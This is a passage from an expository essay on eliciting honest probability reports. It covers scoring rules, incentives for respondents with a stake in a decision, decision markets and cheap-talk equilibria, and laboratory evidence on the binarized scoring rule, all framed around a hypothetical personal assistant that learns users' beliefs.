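Hedging depends on a dollar being worth more to the respondent in some circumstances than in others, but a stake in the decision can distort reports even if every dollar is worth the same. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested stakes in the event experimentally, while the effect of a stake in the decision is easy to calculate theoretically.

Suppose an assistant becomes steadily more cautious as the reported probability rises, and the user likes caution. Raising the report from 0 to 1 would be worth b dollars to them, and smaller changes are worth proportionally less. The assistant pays K dollars times the quadratic score, so a user who believes p and reports q loses K(q − p)² on average compared with an honest one. The user chooses q to maximise

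bq − K(q − p)².

The first term rises by b for each unit of q. The second costs an extra 2K(q − p) per unit, which is nothing at first and grows with the size of the lie. The two balance at

q = p + b/(2K).

With b = $2 and K = $8, the user overstates their belief by 12.5 percentage points. If they believe 80% and are undecided about a gamble, they report 92.5%, and the assistant infers that a loss hurts them about 12 times as much as a gain pleases them, instead of 4 times. The user gains 12.5 cents on average from this lie, and even someone with a tiny stake does best by lying a little.

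Cutting the bias to one percentage point takes K = $100. An honest user who believes 80% would then earn $84 on average for a single answer. The assistant can get some of this back by charging a fixed fee, which doesn't affect the incentives. With a fee of $75, this user would earn $9 on average but would owe $39 whenever the event didn't happen, and it's hard to imagine people using an app that charges them like this.

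If the assistant knows b, it can avoid the expense by subtracting the bias, since everyone with the same b shifts their report by the same amount (except close to 100%, which reports can't exceed). But users differ in how much caution they want, and some want less. If a user's b could be anywhere from −$2 to $2, a report of 80% could come from any belief between 67.5% and 92.5%.

### Decisions that flip at a threshold

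Many decisions don't change gradually. A travel assistant might book the later flight if the reported chance of missing the connection is at least 75%, and keep the original flight otherwise. Suppose getting the later flight is worth B dollars to the user. A user who believes less than 75% but wants the later flight has no reason to go beyond 75%, so their cheapest useful lie is to report exactly that. If their belief is a distance d below the threshold, the lie costs Kd² on average. They tell it if Kd² is less than B, which means when

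d < √(B/K).

With B = $2 and K = $8, this covers everyone whose belief is within 50 percentage points of the threshold. Someone whose belief is 30% gives up $1.62 in expected payments to get a flight worth $2 more to them.

No finite payment stops all of this lying, because there can always be someone whose belief is so close to the threshold that lying barely reduces their expected payment. Halving the range of beliefs at which people lie takes four times the payment. The table gives the results when b and B are both $2.

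| K | Bias when the decision changes gradually | Distance from the threshold within which people lie |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 12.5 points | 50 points |
| $100 | 1 point | about 14 points |
| $200 | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| $20,000 | 0.005 points | 1 point |

The harm from lying depends on how the assistant uses the answer. If it uses the answer only to choose a flight, lies do little harm under a large payment, because the people who still lie are those for whom the two flights were nearly equally good by the assistant's standard. Suppose the harm from a wrong booking rises in proportion to the distance between the user's belief and the threshold, and users' beliefs are spread evenly. Then quadrupling K halves the range of beliefs at which people lie and also halves the average harm per lie, so the total harm falls to a quarter. Small lies near the threshold are more of a problem if the assistant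 also stores the report to work out the user's values, because a cluster of users will report exactly 75% and the assistant can't tell which of them believed it.

A random threshold makes large lies less attractive. Suppose the assistant draws the threshold after receiving the report, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each extra percentage point in the report then raises the chance of the later flight by one point, which is the gradual case with b = B. With K = $8, a uniform shift of 12.5 points replaces lies of up to 50 points. However, the assistant will sometimes make a booking that is wrong by its own estimate. Keeping a fixed threshold secret has a similar effect as long as users can't guess it, but people who use an assistant every day will probably learn roughly where it is.

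### Paying people to give up their interest

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) takes a more direct approach by cancelling the respondent's interest in the decision. In the main example, a company's strategy chief asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell, and will fund it if the probability is high enough. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

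Boutilier's compensation rule has two parts:

payment = proper score − what the respondent gains from the decision taken.

The respondent receives this payment and also benefits from the decision itself. The benefit and the deduction cancel, leaving only the proper score, which rewards honesty. In the flight example, the assistant would pay $8 times the quadratic score and deduct $2 whenever it booked the later flight. A user who believed 65% and claimed 75% would get the later flight, worth $2 more to them, but lose $2 in payment and another 8 cents on average for inaccuracy.

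Boutilier proved that every rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, although the proper score can vary. The respondent doesn't need to know how the principal, who makes the decision, will choose. The principal can announce the scoring rule, promise to deduct whatever the respondent gains from the decision, and reveal the decision later.

Getting people to take part is harder. A division head who expects the project to go ahead anyway may prefer to say nothing and keep the whole benefit. To prevent this, the principal must make the respondent's total gain from an honest answer at least as large as their gain from their favourite decision, whatever the respondent believes. This can be expensive if the respondent's interests directly oppose the principal's, but the principal need not pay anything if the two always want the same decision. Boutilier therefore advises asking people whose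 interests are close to the principal's, or whose stakes are small.

All of this assumes that the principal knows what each decision is worth to the respondent. Boutilier also considered a principal who knows only a range, δ dollars wide, for the value of each combination of decision and outcome. If the principal picks any estimate within each range and deducts it, the respondent can gain at most 2δ by lying. If the estimates come from the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, the maximum gain is δ. With K times the quadratic score, a lie of size d costs the respondent Kd², so in the midpoint case they will never shift their report by more than √(δ/K). This is the threshold formula with the principal's uncertainty, δ, in place of the user's stake. For example, if K = $8 and each range is 8 cents wide, the respondent will shift their report by at most 10 percentage points.

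Only lies that change the decision matter to the principal, so Boutilier suggests a scoring rule with harsher penalties near the thresholds, and the harshest where a wrong decision would do the most harm. This suits a company with one product to approve, but it's less useful for an assistant meant to learn from every report.

### The circle

An assistant that tried to use compensation rules would face a circular problem. It asks for the user's belief because it doesn't know their values, but to make them answer honestly, it has to deduct what each decision is worth to them, which depends on those values.

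When the user who declined a gamble reports their chance of winning, the report will affect the assistant's estimate of L, the user's dislike of losses, and so the risks the assistant takes on their behalf next month. A user with L = 2 and a user with L = 6 have very different interests in those later decisions, so they need different deductions. Choosing the right deduction would therefore require most of the information the assistant is trying to collect.

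Boutilier answered a version of this objection by arguing that a strategy chief nearly always has a rough idea of what a project is worth to a division head, and that ignoring the bias this creates makes it impossible to trust the forecast at all. That seems right for companies, but an assistant with a new user has much less information for estimating what an outcome is worth to that user, and it may need the most answers when those estimates are worst.

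The assistant could make some progress by starting with a rough guess, getting roughly honest answers, and improving from there, but the largest possible lie shrinks only with the square root of δ. With K = $8, cutting δ from 8 cents to 2 cents only halves that lie, from 10 points to 5. To get it down to one point, the assistant would have to know the user's interest in each decision to within a twelfth of a cent. Even a good estimate of someone's values therefore leaves room for a noticeable lie about their beliefs. To reduce it further, the assistant would need outside information, such as choices the user made before they knew that anything was learning from them.

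### When the payment itself creates a stake

Paying people for accuracy can give them a stake in a decision they otherwise don't care about. This happens when the decision determines which forecasts anyone can check. If the assistant asks how likely the traveller is to be late on each of two routes, it will only see what happens on the route it books.

Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 to guide choices of this kind. Forecasters predict what would happen under each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that these markets don't reward honesty the way ordinary prediction markets do. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast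 is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays for improvements on the previous forecast, using a version of the quadratic rule.

If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind. The expert earns nothing because they haven't changed the wind forecast, even though their correction to the solar forecast saved the company from a mistake. If they instead claim that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar. The market then settles the solar forecast, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for having corrected it. The expert therefore does better by lying, which leads the company to choose the worse investment.

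Chen and colleagues proved that a market can avoid this problem only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. If the company will never try solar, nothing can penalise a false statement about it. The company must also divide each score by the probability of the option it chose. If it picks its preferred option 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, a forecast about the unlikely option counts a hundred times as much when the company tries it. On average, the expert then scores what they would if the company could observe both investments. The honest expert now expects 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The lie about wind loses 0.32 points on average, which more than cancels the gain.

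Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will work equally hard on all the questions if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

The decision maker can make the chance of picking a bad option as small as they like, but not zero. Chen and colleagues concede that people may not believe a threat to take an option everyone thinks is bad. Very small chances also lead to rare, enormous payments, which people who dislike risk will respond badly to. Under this rule, a travel assistant would occasionally book a connection that the user has just said they will miss.

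Randomising also doesn't remove an interest the respondent already had. The experts in Chen and colleagues' model care which option the company picks only because it affects their scores. Boutilier's experts care about the decision itself, but they predict something it can't affect. Neither model covers a traveller who prefers one of two routes and has to forecast delays on both.

### Shares instead of forecasts

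A decision maker can avoid randomising by asking for a recommendation and giving the expert a share of the results. An expert who owns 1% of the project wants it to go well, so they recommend the best option they know of. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such a scheme can give the expert a strict incentive to recommend honestly and to reveal how good they expect the outcome to be on average, but not to reveal anything else about the outcome.

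The reason is that a reward for any other kind of accuracy favours predictable options. Suppose the best action makes every possible outcome equally likely, and a bad action always leads to failure. Under the version of the quadratic score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, an honest forecast of the bad action earns the full score of 1. An honest forecast of the best action earns an average of only 1/2 with two possible outcomes, and less with more outcomes. An expert paid according to this score therefore recommends the bad action.

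Selling shares at a steadily rising price avoids this. If each share pays a dollar when the investment makes a profit, the sale works like the market version of the quadratic rule. The price at which the expert stops buying reveals their probability of a profit, m. If the price rises from zero to one dollar over the sale of one full share, the expert gains m²/2 dollars on average. In the energy example, that is 8 cents for recommending wind, which has a 2/5 chance of a profit, and about 5.6 cents for solar, which has a 1/3 chance. The expert therefore does best by recommending the better investment. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when there are several experts, the decision maker must not let anyone bet against the project, since that person would profit from bad advice.

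Users of a personal assistant already receive all the gains and losses from their own travel plans, so a user with no conflicting interest needs no payment to recommend the right flight. But the recommendation doesn't tell the assistant what the user believes, and adding an expected value wouldn't settle it. Suppose a gamble gains the user 1 with probability p and loses them L otherwise, and they say it is worth 0.25 to them on average. They could have p = 0.75 and L = 2, or p = 0.85 and L = 4, because the expected value mixes beliefs with values, as a choice does.

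Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, found that competition can also remove the incentive to steer decisions towards predictable options. Several experts forecast what each option would lead to, and they are scored so that one expert's gain is always another's loss. Making the outcome easier to predict helps an expert's rivals just as much, so the expert gains nothing by doing it. The decision maker can then pick the option that looks best, without randomising. This could work well for a group of AI forecasters with similar information. It doesn't help much with a user's private beliefs, because there is usually no second person who knows them.

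### When the answer affects its own grade

A respondent may also be able to influence the evidence that decides their payment. Suppose the assistant later uses a language model to judge whether a project finished on time, and the model's input includes the user's own forecast. A confident forecast of success might then make the model more likely to judge that the project finished on time.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, derived a condition under which honest advice survives this. Let γ be the smallest amount by which honesty beats a lie when the grading is fully independent of the report. Let D be the most that the adviser can gain from steering the decision, and S the most that a different verdict can change their payment. Finally, let ε measure how far the adviser's own report can shift the chances of each verdict. Honesty remains the best answer if

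γ > D + 2Sε.

For example, suppose users can only hold and report beliefs of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the assistant pays K times the quadratic score. The smallest lie costs the user K/16, and a different verdict can change the payment by up to K. With K = $100 and D = $2, the condition becomes 6.25 > 2 + 200ε, which holds if a report can shift the verdict by no more than about two percentage points. If a report can shift it by five points, the condition becomes K/16 > 2 + K/10, which no positive K can satisfy, because larger payments increase the reward for influencing the judge as well as the reward for honesty. Della Penna draws the same conclusion in general, that payments can outweigh a limited interest in the decision but can't make up for a judge that respondents can sway too easily. The remedy is to keep the user's forecast from reaching the judge that grades it.

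The example also shows why a short list of answers can help. On a continuous scale, a respondent can always tell a lie small enough to lose almost none of the payment. With five options, the smallest lie is 25 points, so a large enough payment can outweigh any fixed interest in the decision.

### What survives without payment

Most assistants will not pay users for accuracy. Without payment, a user who is asked for an exact probability, and wants the assistant to act on a slightly higher one than they believe, will state the higher one. If the assistant expects this and subtracts the difference, the user has a reason to add twice as much, and so on until the numbers mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that less precise answers can still be informative.

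In their best-known example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to act on the truth, and the sender wants the receiver to act on the truth plus c. Both know c. Suppose the receiver is an assistant, the sender is a user who can only answer "low" or "high", and c is 0.1. There is an equilibrium in which users who believe the truth is below 0.3 say "low" and everyone else says "high". The assistant acts on the average belief in each group, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A user who believes 0.25 would like the assistant to act on 0.35. Because 0.35 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, they honestly say "low". A user who believes 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so they say "high".

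These users would all like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is larger than most of them want. They will all answer truthfully only if the boundary between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. If the assistant put it at 0.5 and took the answers at face value, users between 0.4 and 0.5 would say "high" when they should say "low". Once the assistant allowed for that, users between 0.35 and 0.4 would also want to say "high", and this would continue until the boundary reached 0.3.

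Answers can be more precise when the two parties' interests are closer. The maximum number of categories is the largest whole number N that satisfies 2N(N − 1)c < 1. This gives seven categories if c is 0.01, three if it is 0.05, and two if it is 0.1. Once c reaches 0.25, answers carry no information. Each category is 4c wider than the one below it, because users who want to exaggerate are least believable when they claim high numbers.

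With the two categories, low and high, the assistant's root-mean-square error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about 29 if it had to guess without asking. Both sides would be better off if the user could promise to give exact, honest answers, since the user also suffers when the assistant acts on a crude average. But the user would be tempted to break that promise once the assistant trusted it.

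Crawford and Sobel assumed that the receiver knows c, including its direction, and an assistant often won't. This is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose half of users want the assistant to act on a probability 0.1 above their belief, half want one 0.1 below it, and the assistant can't tell them apart. There is again an equilibrium with two answers, in which the first group says "high" if they believe more than 0.4, and the second if they believe more than 0.6. The assistant acts on 0.26 after "low" and 0.74 after "high". One user in ten gives an answer on the wrong side of 50%, but the typical error is about 16 points, slightly better than when everyone exaggerated in the same direction. The two groups' lies partly cancel out, so the boundary between "low" and "high" can stay in the middle, where it separates people best.

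## Laboratory tests of whether people understand the payments

In theory, an honest report gives the best chance of winning the prize under the binarized scoring rule. Experimenters can check whether people act on this by telling them a probability and then asking them to report it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) did so in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and found that people misreported the probability about twice as often when they could see how each answer would pay.

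They proposed a standard called behavioural incentive compatibility, which requires that real people report truthfully when shown the incentives. They suggested two tests for it, both meant to be easy to pass. First, telling people more about the incentives should make truthful reports more common. Second, when people choose directly among the payments, without being asked for a belief, most should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule failed both tests.

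### Asking for a probability people already know

Danz and colleagues recruited students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. The students saw a red urn and a blue urn, each with five coloured balls. One urn had been selected at random, and the screen gave the chance that it was red, for example three in ten. Students moved a slider to report the percent chance of red. They then saw the colours of two balls drawn one at a time from the selected urn, and gave a new estimate after each. They did this for ten rounds, with an $8 prize for each answer that counted.

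The first answer in each round is the cleanest test, because the student doesn't need to calculate anything or have an opinion. If the screen shows a three-in-ten chance, the truthful report is 30%.

In the main version, students got a lot of information about the payments. The instructions said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of the prize, and described the procedure in words. As students moved the slider, the screen showed their chance of winning with each urn. At 30%, it showed 51% if the urn was red and 91% if it was blue. After each round, students learned which urn it was and their resulting chance of winning.

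Even so, 41.5% of the first answers were false, and 85% of students gave at least one false answer. Students did not improve over the ten rounds. They misreported the stated probability 24.6% of the time when it was 50%, and 52.8% of the time when it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%. The false answers were off by about 17 percentage points on average, too far to be explained by slips of the mouse. Where the stated probability wasn't 50%, about 54% of the false answers lay between it and 50%, and 33% lay between it and the nearer end of the scale. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but comparisons with other versions of the experiment strengthen the evidence for a bias toward 50%.

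### Taking the numbers away

In a second version, Danz and colleagues added a calculator. Students could enter what they believed and see their overall chance of winning for every possible report, which let them check that honesty was best. In a third version, the students saw no numbers except the $8 prize. The instructions told them that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning it, and that they could ask for the exact rule at the end. Only one of the 60 students asked.

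A fourth version added a short description of the rule in words to the version without numbers. The computer draws two random numbers. If the urn is red, the student wins when their report is above the smaller number. If it is blue, they win when their report is below the larger one. This is equivalent to the binarized rule. A student who reports q loses with probability (1 − q)² if the urn is red, since both random numbers must be above q, and with probability q² if it is blue, since both must be below q.

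The last version started without numbers but after each round showed students the chances of winning that their answers had earned, so they learned about the incentives gradually. The table gives the share of false first answers in each version.

| What students saw | Students | All probabilities | Stated probability of 50% | Other probabilities | Other probabilities, moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
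| All the numbers | 60 | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| All the numbers and a calculator | 59 | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 60 | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| A description in words | 60 | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Gradual feedback, rounds 1–2 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Gradual feedback, rounds 9–10 | 60 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

Half of the students who saw no numbers reported the stated probability correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw all of them. The bias toward the centre also disappeared without the numbers. The version with a description in words worked nearly as well, although Danz and colleagues doubt that many students worked out the incentives from it.

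With gradual feedback, false answers became as common as in the main version within four rounds. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of the answers about probabilities other than 50% were falsely shifted toward the nearer end of the scale, and only 8.7% were shifted toward 50%. These figures don't support very well Danz and colleagues' view that the result is more evidence of a bias toward the centre. One possible reason for the extreme answers is that students saw only the chance they had earned with the urn that was actually selected. When the likelier urn came up, as it usually did, a more extreme report would have earned a better chance.

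The best results in the experiment came from telling people that honesty pays without showing them the formula. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending this because people are supposed to respond to the incentive itself, and here they mostly had to take the experimenter's word for it. The benefit may also be hard to sustain. Students lost it after only a few rounds of feedback, and people who use an assistant every day will get far more. An assistant also couldn't honestly tell users that honesty pays unless it were true, and it usually isn't for a user with a stake in the outcome.

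### Why reports drift toward one half

Confusion about the question explains some of the false answers. Students who saw no numbers about the payments still misreported 20.3% of the probabilities other than 50%, and the payment formula can't have misled them. The rate in the main version was 52.8%, so Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the false answers there to the task itself. They attribute another 25%, which the calculator removed, to trouble combining the two chances of winning into one, and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. These shares are rough because students may have misunderstood or ignored the calculator. It mostly helped those who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer.

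Asking people only to choose among the payments gives stronger evidence against the incentives themselves. Danz and colleagues showed 162 people a menu of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, without asking them to report a belief. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as the binarized rule gives for a report of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. They told people that the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of counting, and that otherwise the blue one would count. When red had a 20% chance, 50.6% of people chose a pair closer to the middle of the menu than the best one, and 19.8% chose a more extreme pair, so at most 29.6% chose the best pair. When red had a 30% chance, at most 43.2% did.

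People may choose the middle as insurance, since a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. Students' attitudes to risk in other choices did not predict their false reports, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason. But some people may still dislike a poor chance of the prize with one of the urns, even when they know that urn is unlikely.

Other students seem to have misjudged which answer was best. In a questionnaire afterwards, one described being "pretty risk adverse" and sticking to 50% for the guaranteed 75% chance. Another gave the same answer but called it "my best chance of making the most money", which is wrong whenever the stated probability isn't 50%. An asker who saw only their reports couldn't distinguish the first student's risk aversion from the second's confusion.

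The calculator helps to separate these explanations. With the calculator, the share of reports that moved toward 50% fell from 28.3% to 16.9%, while errors in the other direction hardly changed. This suggests that many students moved toward 50% because they couldn't work out the overall chance. But 16.9% is well above the 5.8% in the version without numbers, so some students may also have wanted insurance.

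All of these problems are worse because a small lie barely lowers a person's overall chance of winning. This can't explain the bias by itself, since an error toward the end of the scale lowers that chance exactly as much as an equal error toward the centre. But it means that even a weak preference for a safer-looking pair of chances can outweigh the incentive to be honest. The temptation is greatest for people who are nearly certain. Someone who is 99% sure but reports 89% raises their chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, and lowers it by only about one percentage point in the likely case. Consistent with this, students' answers moved a larger fraction of the way toward 50% when the stated probability was 20% or 80% than when it was 30% or 70%.

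### Answers drawn to a default

People may also give answers too close to the centre because they start from an even split between the options and don't move far enough away from it. That starting point depends on how the asker divides up the possibilities. It is one half each for two options and one quarter each for four.

In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) tested this by changing the options while keeping the paid question the same. In one experiment, 104 people saw a ball drawn from a selected urn and estimated the chance that the urn was A. Sometimes the only other urn was B. At other times, Zihlmann split B's probability between two identical urns, B and C, which did not change the right answer for A. People reported 50.0% on average with two urns and 45.6% with three.

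Zihlmann used the binarized rule and followed the advice to tell people that accuracy pays but not show them the numbers. That instruction removed the bias toward the centre when Danz and colleagues' students only had to repeat a stated probability, but it did not stop a default answer from influencing people who had to form a belief themselves. People who said they were less certain of their answers stayed closer to the default.

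The effect was much larger when 101 participants estimated the chance that they would rank first in a group of four. Those who divided 100% between "first" and "not first" gave themselves a 37.7% chance on average. Those who divided it among all four ranks gave themselves 21.6%. The average chance of ranking first in a group of four is 25%, so a researcher would have judged people overconfident using the first question but about right using the second.

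Zihlmann found smaller differences outside the laboratory. At the 2022 World Cup, 415 members of a Swiss betting pool predicted four matches. Before Serbia played Switzerland, one group gave a single probability for "Serbia wins or draw", which averaged 40%. The other group gave separate probabilities for a Serbian win and a draw, which added up to 53% on average. These answers implied a 60% chance of a Swiss win in the first group and 47% in the second. In a German central bank survey of 2,477 people, respondents gave inflation between −2% and 2% an average probability of 6% or 9%, depending on how the survey divided up the possible rates.

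If people mix their belief p with a default d, their report is

q = (1 − α)p + αd,

where α is the weight on the default. The asker can estimate α by giving two random groups different defaults and dividing the difference in their average reports by the difference in defaults. In the ranking experiment, this gives (37.7 − 21.6)/(50 − 25), or about 0.64. Solving the equation for p then gives an average belief of 15.5%, which would make these people underconfident. With the urns, α was only 0.26.

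An assistant could be misled in the same way. Suppose a user believes a gamble has an 80% chance of success, is exactly undecided about taking it, and gives the default a weight of 0.26. Being undecided at those odds means that a loss hurts them 4 times as much as a gain pleases them. If the assistant asks about success and failure, the user reports about 72% for success, and the assistant infers a ratio of 2.6. If it splits failure into "partial" and "complete", the user reports about 68%, and the assistant infers 2.1.

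Zihlmann's correction works better for groups than for individuals, because it uses the same α for everyone. In the urn experiment, the corrected figure was at least as close to the right answer as the raw report about 80% of the time. But the average error was not significantly smaller, since the correction can increase the error for people who don't rely on the default. In the ranking experiment, the average chance participants gave themselves of ranking first was 15.5% after correction, and 15.8% of participants picked first as their most likely rank. Zihlmann takes this match as support for the correction, but I would not put much weight on it, because the two percentages measure different quantities.

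### A finding that changed with the instructions

Biased reports can change the conclusions of a study. Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men chose to compete more often than women who performed equally well, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the difference. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara.

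The students added up two-digit numbers for two minutes at a time. They chose between earning 50 cents per correct answer and entering a tournament that paid $2 per correct answer to the top scorer of four people and nothing to the other three. They then reported how likely they thought they were to have come first, second, third or fourth. The binarized rule rewarded accuracy with a chance to win $4. Only one of the two groups saw the numbers behind the rule.

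Men entered the tournament more often in both groups. Among the 74 students who saw no numbers, women rated their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points lower than men with the same performance. Taking these beliefs into account reduced the gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15, much as in the original study. Among the 68 who saw the numbers, the gap in confidence was only 4 points and not statistically significant. Taking beliefs into account did not reduce the gap in entry for this group, so a researcher who studied only these students would have concluded that confidence didn't help explain it.

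This is probably because the men's beliefs were further from the centre, so the numbers moved their reports more. Danz and colleagues produced a similar pattern by artificially moving some of the first group's reports to the centre. They could not recover the first group's results from the second group's reports.

This comparison is less certain than the urn experiment because it included so few students. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, but their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 15 points on that difference. Recalde and Vesterlund provided some support for the version without numbers in 2022, when they repeated the study with 263 people and asked them only for their most likely rank. They also found a clear gap in confidence, which explained part of the gap in entry.

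Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions when researchers don't need an exact probability, such as which outcome is most likely, with a payment if it happens, or whether a belief is above a certain threshold. The payment is then easy to explain, and a wrong answer can cost more. Such questions would suit an assistant that has to decide whether to book a later flight, but a yes-or-no answer gives it less information about how much the user dislikes losses.

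### Other payment rules

Danz and colleagues found the same problem with the quadratic scoring rule, which they tested online with 60 people who saw the numbers and 60 who didn't. When the stated probability wasn't 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among people who saw the numbers and 25.6% among those who didn't. In theory, people who dislike risk should misreport somewhat under this rule, but again participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

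Holt and Smith (2016) compared the quadratic rule, probability matching and a menu of lottery choices in a similar urn task. Danz and colleagues report that 20% to 33% of the participants in that study misreported a stated probability of 50%. This is close to the 20% to 26% in the table, which barely changed with the instructions. These errors probably reflect ordinary confusion and carelessness. They aren't evidence for or against a bias toward the centre, because 50% is already the centre.

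Holt and Smith's evidence favoured a form of probability matching that asks people where they would switch from a bet on the event to a lottery. Their instructions for this method didn't explain how each answer changed the chance of winning, while those for the quadratic rule included a table of payments. The method's better results may therefore be partly due to how the instructions were written rather than to the rule itself.

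*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* reports laboratory experiments with a clock version of probability matching, in which people drop out when they prefer the lottery on the screen. The clock version did better than asking people to state a number. This was partly because it did not record some naive participants' mistakes, but participants were also more likely to follow the best strategy with it.

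Some of the evidence for the binarized rule comes only from comparisons with the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated Hossain and Okui's comparison but gave each participant only one of the rules. They confirmed the original results, which favoured the binarized rule. This doesn't contradict Danz and colleagues, because the binarized rule can be better than the quadratic rule and still lead many people to misreport. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

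Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original experiment's data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. A mistake in the analysis is therefore unlikely, but the result could still be peculiar to the Pittsburgh students. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment in which people predict results of the UK National Lottery, whose odds are known, and also choose among the bare lotteries.

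### Whether paying helps at all

Danz and colleagues found that explaining the payment can make answers less accurate. Because they offered a prize in every version of their experiment, they couldn't test whether the students would have been just as accurate without any payment. Other studies have compared paid questions with unpaid ones, with conflicting results.

*Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared an unpaid question with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. Participants reported how likely they thought the other player was to make each choice. The unpaid reports were as accurate as the paid ones, and participants' probabilities for an event and its opposite were as consistent with each other without payment as with it. The paid reports better predicted participants' own choices in the game. The study found no differences among the five paid methods,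 although theorists have put much effort into distinguishing them.

Predicting the person's own behaviour may be the more important test for an assistant, because the aim is to learn which belief led to a choice. *Sustainability Preferences* (Bauer, Dong and Jiao, 2025) also found that the return expectations investors gave under two paid methods predicted how they divided their money between investments, while their unpaid answers on a rating scale did not. But the paid and unpaid questions differed in form too, so payment may not fully explain the difference.

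In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) ran a larger comparison with 470 American online workers. They paid 155 a flat fee for each answer, 157 by probability matching and 158 by the binarized rule. The workers first estimated the chances of events such as die rolls, where the right answer is known. On average, the three groups were equally accurate. Less educated workers were more accurate with probability matching and the binarized rule than with the flat fee, which would be surprising if complicated rules mainly confuse people. But the study was designed to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed small ones.

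The workers then judged whether factual statements were true, such as whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy (it didn't), and estimated how well other people would do. On these questions, the flat-fee group answered exactly 50% most often and the binarized group least often. People can have different reasons for answering 50%, which can explain why this looks like the opposite of what Danz and colleagues found. Someone who doesn't want to think about a question can answer 50%, and a payment for accuracy gives them a reason to think. The students with the urns already knew the probability, so the payment couldn't improve their knowledge and could only tempt them to report a different number.

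Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, returned to probabilities with known answers and found that both payment methods led to larger errors than an unpaid question. The errors were larger under the binarized rule than under probability matching. Both methods also took more time and effort. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the blog of the research centre that published the paper, people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under probability matching, but not under the binarized rule.

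There is also good evidence that payment improves people's answers. Healy's lecture notes of September 2025 list experiments in which payment brought estimates closer to the truth, for example when people guessed average scores on a business school entrance exam or predicted what others would do in a game. In other studies on the list, unpaid participants tended to fall back on answers such as 50% or 100%. In a randomised trial, Rholes and Wabitsch (2024) found that paying for accuracy reduced the upward bias in people's inflation expectations by 3.4 percentage points and their disagreement by a third. Paid answers also predicted spending better than unpaid ones.

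Effort may explain most of this. If people have to work out an answer, payment gives them a reason to do so. Wilson (2024), in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation*, argues that strong, clear incentives matter most in these cases. If people already know the answer, payment helps little and may distract or mislead them. One study on Healy's list, by Burfurd and Wilkening, found both effects. When people had to revise a probability after seeing new evidence, payment reduced errors among those with a basic grasp of how to do it and made no difference to the rest. When the evidence was uninformative and no revision was needed, payment made people without that grasp less accurate. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's results fit the explanation less well, since predicting another player takes some thought and payment still didn't improve accuracy.

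The asker doesn't always want more effort. In the notes, Healy asks whether payment should improve people's beliefs or only reveal them. To explain why a user declined a gamble yesterday, an assistant needs the belief the user had then. If a prize for accuracy makes the user think hard about the odds today, the user may give a better estimate that played no part in yesterday's choice.

None of these comparisons shows that people will be honest without payment when a lie is profitable. The participants had no stake in how anyone would use their answers. Burdea and Woon's flat-fee workers earned the same 20 cents per answer whatever they said, so telling the truth took only the effort of working it out. The closest thing to a motive for lying was probably pride, when people estimated their own rank. By contrast, a traveller who wants a later flight and can get it by reporting 75% instead of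 65% has a practical reason to lie. Unpaid questions may well be good enough for users who don't mind what the assistant does with the answer, but these experiments didn't measure how honest users would be when they do mind.

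## Laboratory tests of hedging, and of whether asking disturbs the choice

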